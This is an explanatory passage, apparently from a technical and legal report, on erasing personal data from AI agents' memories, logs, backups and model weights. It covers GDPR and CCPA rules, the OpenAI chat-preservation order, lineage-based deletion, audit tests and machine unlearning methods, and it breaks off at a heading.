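An agent that has contacted forty services on her behalf can meet this duty only if it recorded what it sent to each one. Ding and colleagues include a deletion request that has only partly spread through a system in the state that an agent's operator has to manage. Here, the operator would need to know which recipients it still has to notify.

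### Deletion when nobody asks

Under the storage limitation principle in Article 5(1)(e), an organisation may keep data that identifies people only for as long as the data's purpose requires. Once the 14th had passed, the company should have deleted the diet note or identified another lawful purpose for it, without waiting for the email.

Some memories can be kept for a long time. If a user asked the assistant to remember her penicillin allergy, the note still serves its purpose two years later. But the ICO warns organisations against giving agents access to personal information just because it might be useful one day. This warning is hard to apply to an agent's notes, since every note is a guess about future use. To address this, the designer can decide the purpose and retention period of each type of note before the agent writes any.

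The EDPB recommends documenting retention periods, for example in a "data deletion matrix" that lists each type of data with its legal basis and retention period. An organisation must also tell people how long it will keep their data, or how it decides this.

### Conclusions the agent drew itself

The user's request may also cover things she never said. Suppose the assistant wrote "anxious about hospitals" after reading her questions about the operation.

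The leading case on such judgments is *Nowak* (C-434/16), which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2017. An Irish trainee accountant had failed an exam and asked for his script. The Court held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. The term covers opinions and assessments as well as facts, if the information relates to the person through its content, purpose or effect. The note about hospitals is also an assessment of a particular person, so it is personal data whether or not it is true.

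The Court added that a candidate can't use the right to correct data to change wrong exam answers, because the script accurately shows what he wrote. By the same reasoning, a transcript in which a user gets a date wrong is an accurate record of what she typed. In an earlier case, *YS and Others* (2014), the Court held that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not itself personal data, although the facts about the applicant were. A company might use that case to argue that an agent's reasoning about a general rule falls outside an erasure request, but the argument wouldn't cover a note about what the user is like.

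Agents can produce a lot of this material, and much of it may be wrong. In a hypothetical example from *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026), a user with a gluten allergy asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and the assistant records that the user is no longer allergic. She would probably rather have the record corrected than deleted, and Article 16 gives her the right to a correction. The ICO also warns that an agent may infer health or other sensitive information during a task that doesn't call for it. The organisation then needs a legal basis for processing that information too.

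### People who never used the agent

Third parties have the same rights, but they may not know they need them because they may not know an agent is processing their data. The ICO calls this "invisible processing". As an example of an inaccurate record, it describes a lettings company whose AI agent uses wrong information to judge a prospective tenant. Once the agent has combined many sources and drawn its own conclusions, the original error can be hard to find.

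When a user mentions a sister's divorce in a chat, the sister may never learn that the assistant recorded it. Article 14 of the GDPR generally requires a controller to tell people within a month when it obtains their data from someone else, unless doing so would take disproportionate effort. A company with millions of users would probably rely on that exception, since it may know her only as "my sister".

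If someone finds out that an assistant has stored a note about her from a user's conversations and asks for erasure, the company has to find the note in that user's memory store. It can ask her for details that would help identify her there, such as the user's name. But confirming that it holds a note would reveal to her what the user has been discussing with the assistant.

Lawyers can reasonably disagree about what the company owes her. The company could compare itself to an email provider, which stores its users' private messages and doesn't delete one just because it mentions somebody. The comparison is weaker for an agent that picked out the divorce, summarised it and put it on a page about the family, because the company decided that the agent would work this way. That makes the company look like a controller of the page, even if it is only a processor of the original message.

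The sister never gave consent, so the company would probably claim a legitimate interest in storing the page. If she objected, the company would need compelling reasons that override her interests, and "the assistant can give better family advice" seems a poor one. Deleting the page would also remove part of the user's memory, since the same information can be about two people. Not writing the page is still the easiest solution.

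### California's narrower right

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives residents a right to delete that differs from the GDPR's in several ways.

| | GDPR | CCPA |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Most organisations that control personal data | For-profit businesses above certain revenue or data thresholds |
| What the right covers | Data about the person from any source, if a ground applies | Information the business collected from the person, with no ground needed |
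| Deadline | One month, plus up to two more | 45 days, plus up to 45 more |
| Who else must hear about it | Everyone who received the data | Service providers, contractors, and companies that bought the data or received it for advertising |

The words "collected from" greatly limit what a person can have deleted from an agent's memory. The sister in the example gave the company no information, so even if she could see a page about her divorce, she would have no right under this provision to have it deleted.

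It is less clear whether an erasure request covers inferences. Loomba and Leong point out that the CCPA treats inferences used to profile someone as personal information, but a business can argue that it generated an inference and didn't collect it from the user. The user can reply that "vegetarian" just repeats what she said. Her argument is weaker for conclusions further from her own words, such as "anxious about hospitals".

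The CCPA also has a broad exception for internal uses that the consumer would reasonably expect. A company could claim that this exception covers an assistant's memory, but a user who has asked for a memory to be deleted doesn't expect the company to keep using it.

AB 1008, an amendment in effect since January 2025, clarifies that personal information can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". Notes in a database were already covered, so the change matters mainly for data in a model's weights. The amendment doesn't specify how a business should delete that data.

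### What regulators have found and advised

In 2025, 32 European privacy authorities examined how organisations handle erasure, and 764 organisations responded. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted the results on 10 February 2026. Nearly two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as average. Seventeen raised concerns about missing, incomplete or outdated procedures, and half were concerned about backups.

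Most of the organisations had received no requests in the previous two years, so many had little practice. Some let people delete an account or an app but kept the data behind it, and considered the request complete. One assumed that erasure did not cover its emails. An agent's operator could easily make a similar mistake by deleting the visible memories but leaving the transcripts.

The survey also found that organisations often anonymise data when someone asks them to delete it. That is lawful if nobody can identify the person afterwards, but some organisations had only masked part of the data or replaced names with codes. A note about a teacher's surgery on the 14th may still identify her without her name, especially if it is stored with her address.

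The two regulators' publications on agents carry different weight. The ICO published its report on 8 January 2026 (Lewis Silkin, 2026), and Inside Privacy notes that it is explicitly not guidance. The AEPD followed on 18 February with what Pliauškaitė describes as the first guidance this detailed on the subject from a European authority.

The AEPD wants designers to make it possible to erase, correct and restrict data in both an agent's working memory and its logs. It describes a range of designs, from one large store to separate compartments for each purpose, case and user. Separate compartments make an erasure request much easier, because the operator can search one person's compartment without relying on a model to identify that person's notes in a shared store. The AEPD also points out that switching memory off is different from prompting the agent to disregard what it has stored.

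The main European document on trained models is the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, from December 2024. It concludes that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, so authorities have to judge each case. This matters for an erasure request if the company has used its agent's transcripts for training.

### Logs under the EU's AI Act

Privacy law encourages operators to delete data, but the EU's AI Act requires some of them to keep records. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's credit. An ordinary personal assistant doesn't normally count as high-risk, so its maker can't use this rule to justify keeping deleted chats.

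The duty was set to apply to uses like hiring from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The regulation also lets the EU's AI Office order companies under its supervision to keep any data and documents it needs to check their compliance.

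Suppose in 2028 a rejected job applicant asks a company to erase her data two months after its agent screened her. On one reading, the six-month retention rule is a legal obligation, so the exception in Article 17(3) lets the company keep the log. datenschutz notizen, a German privacy blog, calls the six months a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. But the rule doesn't apply where other law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. A privacy lawyer could therefore argue that the GDPR requires the company to remove any personal details that don't need to be in the log.

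The EDPB and the European Commission have been drafting joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR interact, according to the slides *AI Act and GDPR Interplay*. A company can avoid much of the problem by keeping personal details out of the log from the start. The AEPD suggests that when several tasks share a component such as a language model, the component's log should record each request's source and type, but not its content. The company can then keep the content in each task's records, under that task's retention period.

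### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT chats

Litigation can require an organisation to keep far more. In the United States, a party to a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, and a litigation hold is the instruction to stop routine deletion of that evidence.

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that OpenAI had trained its models on the newspaper's articles without permission. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (quoted in Engadget, *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*). She wanted to find out whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate amount of evidence of copyright infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025).

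According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, as well as most developers using OpenAI's models through its programming interface. It excluded the Enterprise and Edu plans and developers with a zero-retention agreement, whose data OpenAI never stored. The company says it kept the data covered by the order in a separate secure system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open, and only to meet legal obligations.

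For nearly five months, then, users could delete a chat from their view but could not make OpenAI destroy it. OpenAI objected that the order would make it break its promises to users and conflicted with the GDPR. According to Dataconomy, District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the challenge and emphasised that OpenAI's terms of service allowed it to keep data for legal reasons.

In October 2025 the two sides agreed that OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats had ended on 26 September, so it could return to its usual 30-day deletion. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already preserved, which it says date from April to September 2025, and future output from certain accounts named in the agreement. The range probably starts in April because chats deleted late that month were still awaiting deletion when the order arrived in May. Under the agreement, OpenAI no longer had to keep chats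 from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

A separate dispute continued over chats that users hadn't necessarily deleted. In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The sample ended in November 2024, before the period the preservation order covered.

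A sample might also have been enough for the original question of how deleted chats compared with undeleted ones. If 1% of deleted chats contained relevant material, a random sample of 100,000 would estimate that rate to within about 0.06 percentage points. The plaintiffs might still have wanted particular chats as evidence. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* likewise describes an opportunity for companies to propose proportionate, privacy-conscious terms for this kind of evidence.

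### Keeping data where the agent can't use it

OpenAI's separate system resembles what the GDPR calls restriction of processing. Under Article 18, an organisation can keep storing restricted data but can use it only with the person's consent or for a few purposes, such as legal claims. The EDPB suggests restricting data while an organisation decides on a request and after it lawfully refuses one.

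The Dublin company should therefore stop the assistant from using anything about the surgery on 3 March, even if the decision takes until April. Suppose it then discovers that the restaurant is suing it over false bookings, and that the user's booking is one of those in dispute. It can handle the records as follows:

1. Its lawyers identify what the case needs, which is probably the user's request, the booking and the restaurant's reply.
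2. The company copies those records to a system that the agent, its search index and its consolidation program can't read.
3. It deletes the records from the live system, along with any notes and pages about the surgery that the case doesn't need.
4. It tells the user what it has kept and why, and how she can complain.
5. It records who is responsible for the hold, reviews it regularly, and destroys the copy when the case ends.

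In her original message, the user gave the surgery as the reason for the vegetarian booking. A privacy lawyer may want to remove those words, while a litigator will worry that removing them alters evidence. The company can keep the original sealed and black out the remark in any copy it gives to the other side. The notes the agent derived from the message may also be relevant if the dispute is about why the agent made the booking, so the company shouldn't delete them all automatically.

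Restricting the data helps less when the order comes from a court outside Europe. Under the GDPR, a legal obligation that justifies keeping data must come from EU or national law, so a New York order doesn't qualify by itself, whatever the terms of service allow. OpenAI's better argument would have been the exception for legal claims, which doesn't specify a country. In 2018 guidelines on sending data abroad, the EDPB accepted that similar wording can cover the exchange of evidence before a US trial. But a copyright claim arguably doesn't make it necessary to keep millions of unrelated people's deleted chats. The October agreement released the European chats from the order, so the court never decided the point.

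Restricted data can still leak, and a court can later order its release.

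## Deleting summaries, indexes and backups derived from a message

Once an organisation has agreed to erase a message, it still has to deal with everything the agent made from it. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, give the example of a user called Alice, who tells her assistant that her new door code is 74200. That evening the assistant writes a summary of the day and a separate fact, "Alice's door code is 74200". A week later it uses the summary to write an entry in her profile. If Alice then deletes her message, the code may still be in all of these places:

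| Place | What is left | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Fact, summary and profile | The code itself | Alice deleted only the message |
| Vector index | An embedding of the message | Many indexes mark a vector as deleted but leave it in the file |
| Database file | The original sentence | The database marks the space as free and overwrites it only when it needs it |
| Backup | Everything from the night before | The backup ran before the deletion |

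Software can recover much of the original text from an embedding. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) examined a common type of index that links each vector to similar ones. Marking vectors as deleted did not reduce the number of comparisons that searches made, which suggests that searches were still passing through those vectors. A program could reconstruct text from one of them in about 31 milliseconds.

### Questioning an agent after deletion

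In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent can still reveal a deleted secret. They set up pairs of agents with the same model and background records. One agent read a message containing an invented code, stored a summary of its records and then deleted the message. The other read a neutral message and otherwise went through the same steps. The researchers then asked both agents for the code. If only the first agent could give it, the code must have come from the deleted message.

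When asked a single direct question, the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct agent exposed to the code gave it exactly in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of another 200 that used unfamiliar wording and names. The same model without that exposure did not give the code in any of these cases.

The agent gave the whole code in 136 of the 200 cases (68%). All 136 were among the 150 cases in which at least one record had stated the whole code. In the other 50, separate records held parts of the code, and the agent never gave all of it.

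Splitting up a secret doesn't protect it, though. In another experiment, each code consisted of a region, a word and a number. The memory listed the three parts separately, along with the rule for combining them, but never the complete code. Qwen, Mistral and Phi-3 models still reconstructed it in 62% to 99% of cases. When the number was missing, no model gave the complete code, but the models revealed the other two parts in at least 66% of cases, which would leave an attacker only the number to guess.

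Removing or rebuilding every summary that drew on the deleted message reduced recovery of the code to zero. A filter that stopped the agent from saving the code again did not help, because the code was already in the summary. With a longer series of questions, the agent gave the code in 73.5% of cases with or without the filter.

All three models are small and date from 2024, and the secrets were random codes. The "summary" was just the text of the records joined together, so it was certain to contain any code stated in the message. The 68% therefore measures how often a small model answered correctly from a surviving copy, not how often real summaries retain a secret.

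In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted random tokens in chat histories that a model had summarized, then deleted the original text. About 20% of the tokens could still be recovered from the summaries, the same share as without any deletion. The other summaries had left the token out. Rewriting, deleting or redacting the summaries reduced the share to zero, although this part of the study used only 50 chat histories.

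### When the assistant claims to have forgotten

An assistant's confirmation is poor evidence of deletion. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives an example in which a user removed a sensitive fact from Microsoft Copilot's saved memories and asked Copilot to forget it. Copilot said it wouldn't retain the fact but later mentioned it again, because it was still in the chat history. ChatGPT also brought up a fact that a user had asked it to forget. A Gemini user deleted the messages that mentioned Paris, but the remaining replies still made it easy to work out where the user lived.

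Ohrimenko then tested agents that kept the whole conversation in context and were told to remove anything the user asked them to. An agent using gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, answered 98.5% of questions about personal facts correctly after being asked to remove them, compared with 100% before. On facts about invented authors, its accuracy rose from 89% to 95%. The requests may have helped it remember, because each one repeated the fact shortly before the question. A system should therefore act on a deletion request without saving its text.

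Dedicated memory software didn't do much better. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, tested six memory systems on 135 requests to forget something. To pass, a system had to store the information, remove it when asked, and resist attempts to extract it. It also had to keep unrelated memories and be able to learn a similar new fact. No system passed on more than two requests (1.5%). Some left the information easy to extract, while others deleted far more than the user had asked.

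### Following the lineage

Ohrimenko's own system, DeLLM, keeps the lineage of every text and uses it to carry out deletions. The method has four steps:

1. **Record what the writer saw.** Whenever the model writes something, the software saves a list of every text in its context, including earlier messages and retrieved memories. These are the new text's parents. The software assembled the context, so it can make this list without looking inside the model.
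2. **Find the descendants.** Starting from the deleted message, the software finds every text that has it as a parent, then every text that has one of those as a parent, and so on. For Alice, this leads to the fact and the summary, and then to the profile entry.
3. **Remove them all,** along with their embeddings.
4. **Rebuild what should stay.** If the day's summary also covered a dentist's appointment, the model writes a new summary from the surviving messages. It must not work from the old summary, which contains the code.

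In Ohrimenko's test, DeLLM reduced correct answers about removed personal facts from 100% to 2.5%, close to the 1 to 2% that a model with no memory guessed correctly. DeLLM still answered the questions about other facts.

If a system counts only the texts most similar to a new memory as its parents, instead of everything in the context, it can miss some sources, because a model can use a text without producing anything that closely resembles it. When Ameur and colleagues counted only the three most similar texts, the topic of 13 out of 71 deleted secrets remained in readable memories with the largest model they tested.

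Searching for similar messages can't replace lineage either. Ohrimenko tried deleting everything that resembled the request, but matching DeLLM's deletion rate required such a loose definition of "similar" that accuracy on the facts the user wanted to keep fell from 100% to 25.8%.

The lineage also has to cover any session that is still running. In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that deleting a stored memory during a session didn't reduce leaks, because the session's own summaries and plans still contained the information. Even after the words were cut from the source, agents acted on a deleted preference in 80% of episodes without mentioning it. The researchers instead restore a saved state from before the agent saw the information and replay the rest of the session without it. If the information arrived at step 90 of a 100-step session, the agent has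 to repeat 11 steps, with safeguards so that it doesn't send the same email twice. If no work is in progress, the operator can end the session instead.

### Making the copies unreadable

An operator can follow the lineage to find which memories to delete, but deleting them doesn't remove them from last night's backup. The operator can let the backup expire and keep a list of deleted identifiers, so it can repeat the deletions if it restores that backup. However, the backup may expire later than the law allows.

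In cryptographic erasure, the operator encrypts each memory and destroys the key when someone asks for deletion, which also makes any backup copy unreadable. But if every memory has its own key, destroying the key to a message leaves facts and summaries derived from it readable.

Ameur and colleagues' system, Linera, makes the key to each derived memory depend on the keys to its parents:

key to a message = F(S, tag)

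key to a derived memory = H(keys to all its parents, F(S, tag))

S is a master secret, and each memory's tag is a random identifier. F combines them into a value that nobody can predict without S, and H mixes its inputs into a new key. To read the profile entry, the software needs the key to the summary, which depends on the key to Alice's message. When Alice asks the assistant to forget the message, Linera changes S so that it can no longer produce the value for that message's tag. Nobody can then compute the keys to the fact, the summary or the profile entry, and the software doesn't have to find the copies.

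S can change in this way because it works like a tree. One starting value generates two more, each of those generates another two, and so on until there is a value for every possible tag. In a tree with eight values at the bottom, the software can delete one of them by discarding the starting value and keeping three values from lower down, which can regenerate the other seven but not the deleted one.

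The researchers planted secrets such as door codes in long conversations, had a model write memories from those conversations, and then asked for the secrets to be forgotten. They assumed an attacker who had every file and the current keys. They counted a secret as recovered if the attacker could find its exact text, use its embedding to pick it out from 99 decoys, or read a derived memory that mentioned its topic.

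| Deletion method | Recovered with a 1.5-billion-parameter writer (of 35) | Recovered with a 7-billion-parameter writer (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| Logical deletion | 35 | 70 |
| A separate key for each memory | 22 | 67 |
| A shared key for every five sessions, replaced after a deletion | 22 | 67 |
| Linera, with the three most similar texts as parents | 3 | 13 |
| Linera, with everything in the context as parents | 0 | 0 |

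The larger model copied the exact secret into a derived memory in 60 of 71 cases, compared with 14 of 35 for the smaller one. Models that take better notes may therefore make deletion harder.

Linera's guarantee depends on keeping old versions of S out of the backups, because someone with last week's S and last week's files could read everything. Ameur and colleagues suggest storing S in a hardware security module, a device built to protect keys. The lineage isn't encrypted, so an attacker can still see that a deleted message existed and how many memories came from it.

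### Mem0's history table

Ameur and colleagues also tested deletion in the open-source version of Mem0 (2.2.1), with its default storage on disk. They gave it six messages containing three secrets, and it wrote 11 memories. They then searched for the topics of the secrets and deleted all three memories that matched. None of the remaining memories mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still on the disk.

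Mem0's delete function writes the old text of a deleted memory into a history table. The database file behind its vector index also kept the text. In a longer test with 60 messages, researchers deleted 20 memories and found six secrets in the history database afterwards.

A history table is useful for undoing a mistaken edit, but a developer who offers deletion also has to clear the user's entries from that table. The developer should also compact the database files to remove leftover text in free space. These results cover one version of Mem0 and one storage setup, so developers using another version or the hosted service should run their own check.

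### How many other memories disappear

Deleting everything written with a message in view also removes memories that have nothing to do with it. Suppose users delete each message with probability *p*, independently of the others. A memory written from *f* messages survives only if all of those messages do, so its chance of surviving is:

(1 − p)^f

If users delete 1% of messages, about 4% of memories written from four messages disappear, as do about 73% of memories written from 130 messages.

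The number of messages a memory is derived from grows quickly when the model also reads earlier summaries, because each summary adds all the messages it was derived from. Ameur and colleagues compared two models. One summarised whole sessions and read earlier summaries, and the other wrote facts from four messages at a time. The answer score measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, and covers only questions that can still be answered from the surviving messages.

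| | Whole sessions | Four messages at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of messages behind a memory | 181.5 | 3.8 |
| Memories lost when 1% of messages go | 73.0% | 3.8% |
| Memories lost when 10% of messages go | 99.6% | 32.7% |
| Answer score before deletion | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| Answer score after 1% of messages go | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| Answer score after rebuilding | 27.9 | 31.8 |

(Putting 181.5 into the formula gives a loss of 84%, not 73%. Memories written early on have few messages behind them and survive more often, so the formula has to be applied to each memory and then averaged. That gives 77%.)

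In these conversations, 1% is about 60 messages, more than most users would delete at once. But forgetting just one message removed an average of 58 of the 967 memories in the run with the smaller model. When the researchers added Linera to Mem0, only one of the 11 memories in the short test survived, because Mem0 shows its model the last ten messages each time it writes.

### Smaller contexts and rebuilding

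Writing derived memories from four messages at a time gave better answers even before any deletion. It also copied secrets more often, with 68 of the 71 appearing word for word in at least one, so memories written from small contexts need lineage just as much.

They also have a drawback that this test doesn't measure, because four messages won't reveal a mistake that the agent makes once a week. A designer can avoid this by having the agent write its basic notes from a few messages each, and having a program regenerate wiki pages and preloaded memory from those notes. Deleting a message then removes a few notes, and the program rebuilds the pages that used them.

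Rebuilding was quick in the test. After 1% of messages were deleted, the larger model rewrote its summaries of 169 sessions in 19 minutes on one graphics processor. With four-message contexts, it had to redo only 57 short extracts.

However, a program can rebuild a note only if the note's other source messages still exist. An operator that deletes transcripts early to protect privacy will lose those notes for good. The operator could keep a supporting sentence with each note, as with the train preference, but the lineage would then have to cover that sentence too. The rebuilt text also needs the same review as any other summary.

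### What deletion can't remove

Ameur and colleagues identify three things that no storage scheme can erase: what the model's weights already contain, the same information in other messages, and copies that left the system before the deletion request. If the assistant sent Alice's code to her cleaner, the cleaner still has it. For a door code or a password, the best remedy is to change it.

Other messages can also reveal a secret without stating it. Suppose 74200 is the postcode of Alice's parents, and she once wrote that she uses their postcode as her door code. An assistant that still has that message and their address can work out the code, even after deleting every text that gave 74200 as the door code.

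In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 456 secrets in long invented conversations. About eight other messages contained clues to each secret. In one example, the secret was that a company had hired a firm owned by its finance chief's wife, and the clues were spread across a contract, a company filing and records of a dinner.

The researchers deleted the message that stated each secret and everything derived from it. In one system, the agent then answered 57–60% of questions about the secrets correctly, down from 91–95%, depending on the model. But when given the surviving clues directly, the same models worked out 85–99% of the secrets across all the systems. Deleting ten more messages, chosen by a model, still left 39–76% of the secrets recoverable. On average, deleting the right three messages would have been enough, but the search often missed them because they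 shared few words with the request.

Zhang and colleagues wrote the conversations so that the secrets could be inferred, so these figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary chats. For a serious secret, the assistant could show the user messages about the same people and organisations and let her choose which to delete. Deleting them automatically could remove a lot she wants to keep.

### A deletion test for auditors

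An agent may fail to answer a question because its search missed a surviving memory. An auditor therefore has to examine the files as well as the answers:

1. Set up three copies of the agent with the same model, instructions and ordinary memories. Give two of them the same invented secrets, and give the third neutral messages instead. Include random codes, preferences that affect what the agent does, and facts spread over several messages.
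2. Wait until consolidation, indexing and a backup have all run.
3. Delete the secrets from one of the exposed copies, using the controls that users have. Leave them in the other.
4. Turn off writing to memory and question all three copies in new sessions. Ask for each secret directly and in other words, ask the agent to confirm the value it has on record, and set a task that the secret would affect. Save the full replies.
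5. Search the files of the copy that deleted the secrets, including free space, history tables, logs and a restored backup. Decompress or decrypt files first, and check whether deleted embeddings are still readable.
6. Give a separate model all the surviving memories related to each secret, and ask it to work the secret out.
7. Check that the agent has kept its unrelated memories and can learn a new door code.
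8. Turn writing back on, let the next consolidation run, and repeat steps 4 and 5.

The copy that keeps the secrets shows whether the agent stored them at all. If that copy can't answer either, the other copy's failure to answer doesn't show that the deletion worked. As in the probe audit, memory writes have to be off while the questions are asked, so that they don't change the memory. In one of Saleh and colleagues' tests, all 76 agents that had revealed a code could give it again in a new session when they could save it, compared with 64 when they couldn't.

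The auditor should read the full replies because scoring software can miss a leak. In another of their tests, the software recorded no recoveries for Mistral and Phi-3, although about three quarters of the replies contained the code. The models had put it in a field the software didn't read.

| Result | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reveals the secret | A derived memory survived | Fix the lineage and rebuild |
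| The agent doesn't reveal it, but the files contain it | Free space, a history table or a backup | Clear the files, or use keys that depend on lineage |
| Only the model given the related memories can work it out | Other messages imply it | Ask the user which of them to delete |
| The copy that never saw it also knows it | The secret is easy to guess or came from elsewhere | Replace it and run the test again |

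If the auditor tests 50 secrets and recovers none, the true recovery rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. A clean result also covers only the places the auditor checked. A clean memory store doesn't show that the agent's prompts, weights and saved skills are clean, so *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) recommends comparing them with those of an agent that never saw the secret.

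Some systems issue a receipt for each deletion. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes a receipt that the software signs only after searching each of its stores again to confirm that the data is gone. Such a receipt is better evidence of deletion than a log entry of a delete command, but it doesn't cover backups or copies on other machines. An outside auditor who can't open the files can still run the conversation tests, which can prove that deletion failed but not that it worked.

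## Removing what has been trained into the model

If a model was trained on a fact, it can still produce that fact after an operator deletes every note, summary and backup containing it. Most persistent agents never need facts removed from their weights, because the weights stay fixed while they work. Removal becomes necessary if the provider trains a later model on users' conversations, or if the agent learns by updating its own weights. MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* describes SEAL, a system in which a model writes training examples from new material and uses them to change its own weights permanently.

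Suppose the Dublin company trained its assistant on last winter's conversations, including the user's message about her surgery. To comply fully with her erasure request, the company first has to know that the message was in the training data, so the lineage needs to record which transcripts went into which training run.

### What counts as having forgotten

Unlearning is usually defined by comparison with a model retrained from scratch without the data. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, put the same test questions to both models and define the distance between them as:

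distance = average over the questions of (difference between the two predictions)²

Unlearning succeeds if the distance between the resulting model and one retrained without the deleted data is below a chosen tolerance. A model can meet this standard and still mention a user's surgery if the user also wrote about it on a public blog that stayed in the training data. A model that refuses all questions about hospitals fails, because the retrained model would answer them.

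One test of unlearning is to compare the resulting model with one retrained without the data. A company can rarely run this test on its own product, since having the retrained model would make unlearning unnecessary. Researchers run it on small models and hope that the methods also work on larger ones.

### Retraining one shard out of twenty

Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang introduced machine unlearning in 2015 for models that depend on their training data only through a small number of sums. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) explains that removing a record from such a model only requires updating those sums. A record's contribution can't be separated from a language model's weights this way, because each training step starts from the weights produced by all the earlier steps.

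Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues changed the training itself in *Machine Unlearning* (2019). Their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated), works as follows:

1. Divide the data into shards, with each record in exactly one.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, without passing anything between the models.
3. Give each model its shard one slice at a time, and save the weights before adding each new slice.
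4. Combine the models' predictions, for example by a vote.

To delete a record, the operator restores the weights saved before the model trained on the slice of data containing it, then retrains that one model without the record. This is called exact unlearning because the resulting weights come from training that never used the record.

Bourtoule and colleagues assume that retraining time is proportional to the amount of data. With 20 equal shards, one deletion then takes 5% of the work of full retraining. Dividing each shard into slices saves less. Each stage trains on all the slices so far, so the last stage is the longest, and the operator has to repeat it wherever the record was. With ten slices and the same number of passes at each stage, an average deletion repeats 70% of the shard's training, which lowers the 5% to 3.5%.

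Several deletions at once usually hit several shards. If the operator assigned records at random, the expected number of shards to retrain after *n* deletions is 20 × (1 − 0.95^n):

| Records deleted together | Shards to retrain, on average | Share of full retraining, without slices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 40% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |

If a user's 60 messages are spread across shards, the operator would have to retrain nearly everything to delete them. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) names this as one of SISA's limitations. The operator can avoid it by putting all of a user's messages in the same shard, which keeps the retraining for her request at 5%.

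Each of the 20 models also sees only a twentieth of the data. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) calls the result an ensemble of weak learners, and the 2024 review notes that complex tasks need SISA combined with other methods, such as transfer learning. For an assistant, that could mean starting from a base model trained on other data and sharding only the users' conversations used in the last round of training. The operator would have to keep everyone else's conversations to retrain, which conflicts with deleting transcripts early.

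According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), the guarantee covers only deletion requests that don't depend on the model's output. But people often ask an assistant to forget something because it has just brought the subject up. The paper restores a guarantee by choosing the records for each shard independently. A record can then fall in more than one shard, so deleting it may take more work.

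### Lowering the probability of an answer

If nobody sharded the data, the operator can try an approximate method, which adjusts the existing weights. The simplest is gradient ascent. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the recorded answer to each prompt, and gradient ascent adjusts them in the opposite direction to lower it. The method has no built-in stopping point, so running it too long ruins the model's other abilities too.

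Negative preference optimisation (NPO) weakens the push as it takes effect. Let *r* be the answer's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning. NPO minimises

(2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

where β is a setting the developer chooses. Differentiating this gives the same push as gradient ascent, multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). At the start *r* is 1, so the two methods push equally hard. With β = 1, NPO pushes 18% as hard once the answer is a tenth as likely as before, and 2% as hard once it is a hundredth as likely.

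Other methods also use data that the model should remember. Gradient difference trains normally on this data while reversing training on the data it should forget. KL minimisation keeps the model's predictions on the data it should remember close to what they were before unlearning.

All of these methods need the text that the model is supposed to forget. If the Dublin company destroys the message about surgery first, it can't use any of them. It should keep one restricted copy until the unlearning is finished, then destroy that copy along with any weights saved before the unlearning.

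Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, measured the damage with TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. Because the authors don't exist, a model can only have learned about them from the researchers' training. Lin and colleagues trained two models on all 200 authors and then tried to remove ten. The scores measure how many words the answers share with the correct ones, as a percentage:

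| Method | Qwen3-8B: authors to forget | Qwen3-8B: authors to keep | Llama-3.1-8B: authors to forget | Llama-3.1-8B: authors to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 43.6 | 43.4 | 49.8 | 50.2 |
| NPO | 21.9 | 24.7 | 27.0 | 34.4 |
| Gradient difference | 20.9 | 32.0 | 43.5 | 48.7 |
| KL minimisation | 16.8 | 19.1 | 47.9 | 50.4 |

In each model, the method that removed the most also did the most damage. KL minimisation lowered Qwen's score by 26.8 points on the ten authors to be forgotten and by 24.3 on the 190 it was supposed to protect, but it hardly changed Llama. An operator therefore can't choose a method based on results from a different model.

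### Why a passed test can mislead

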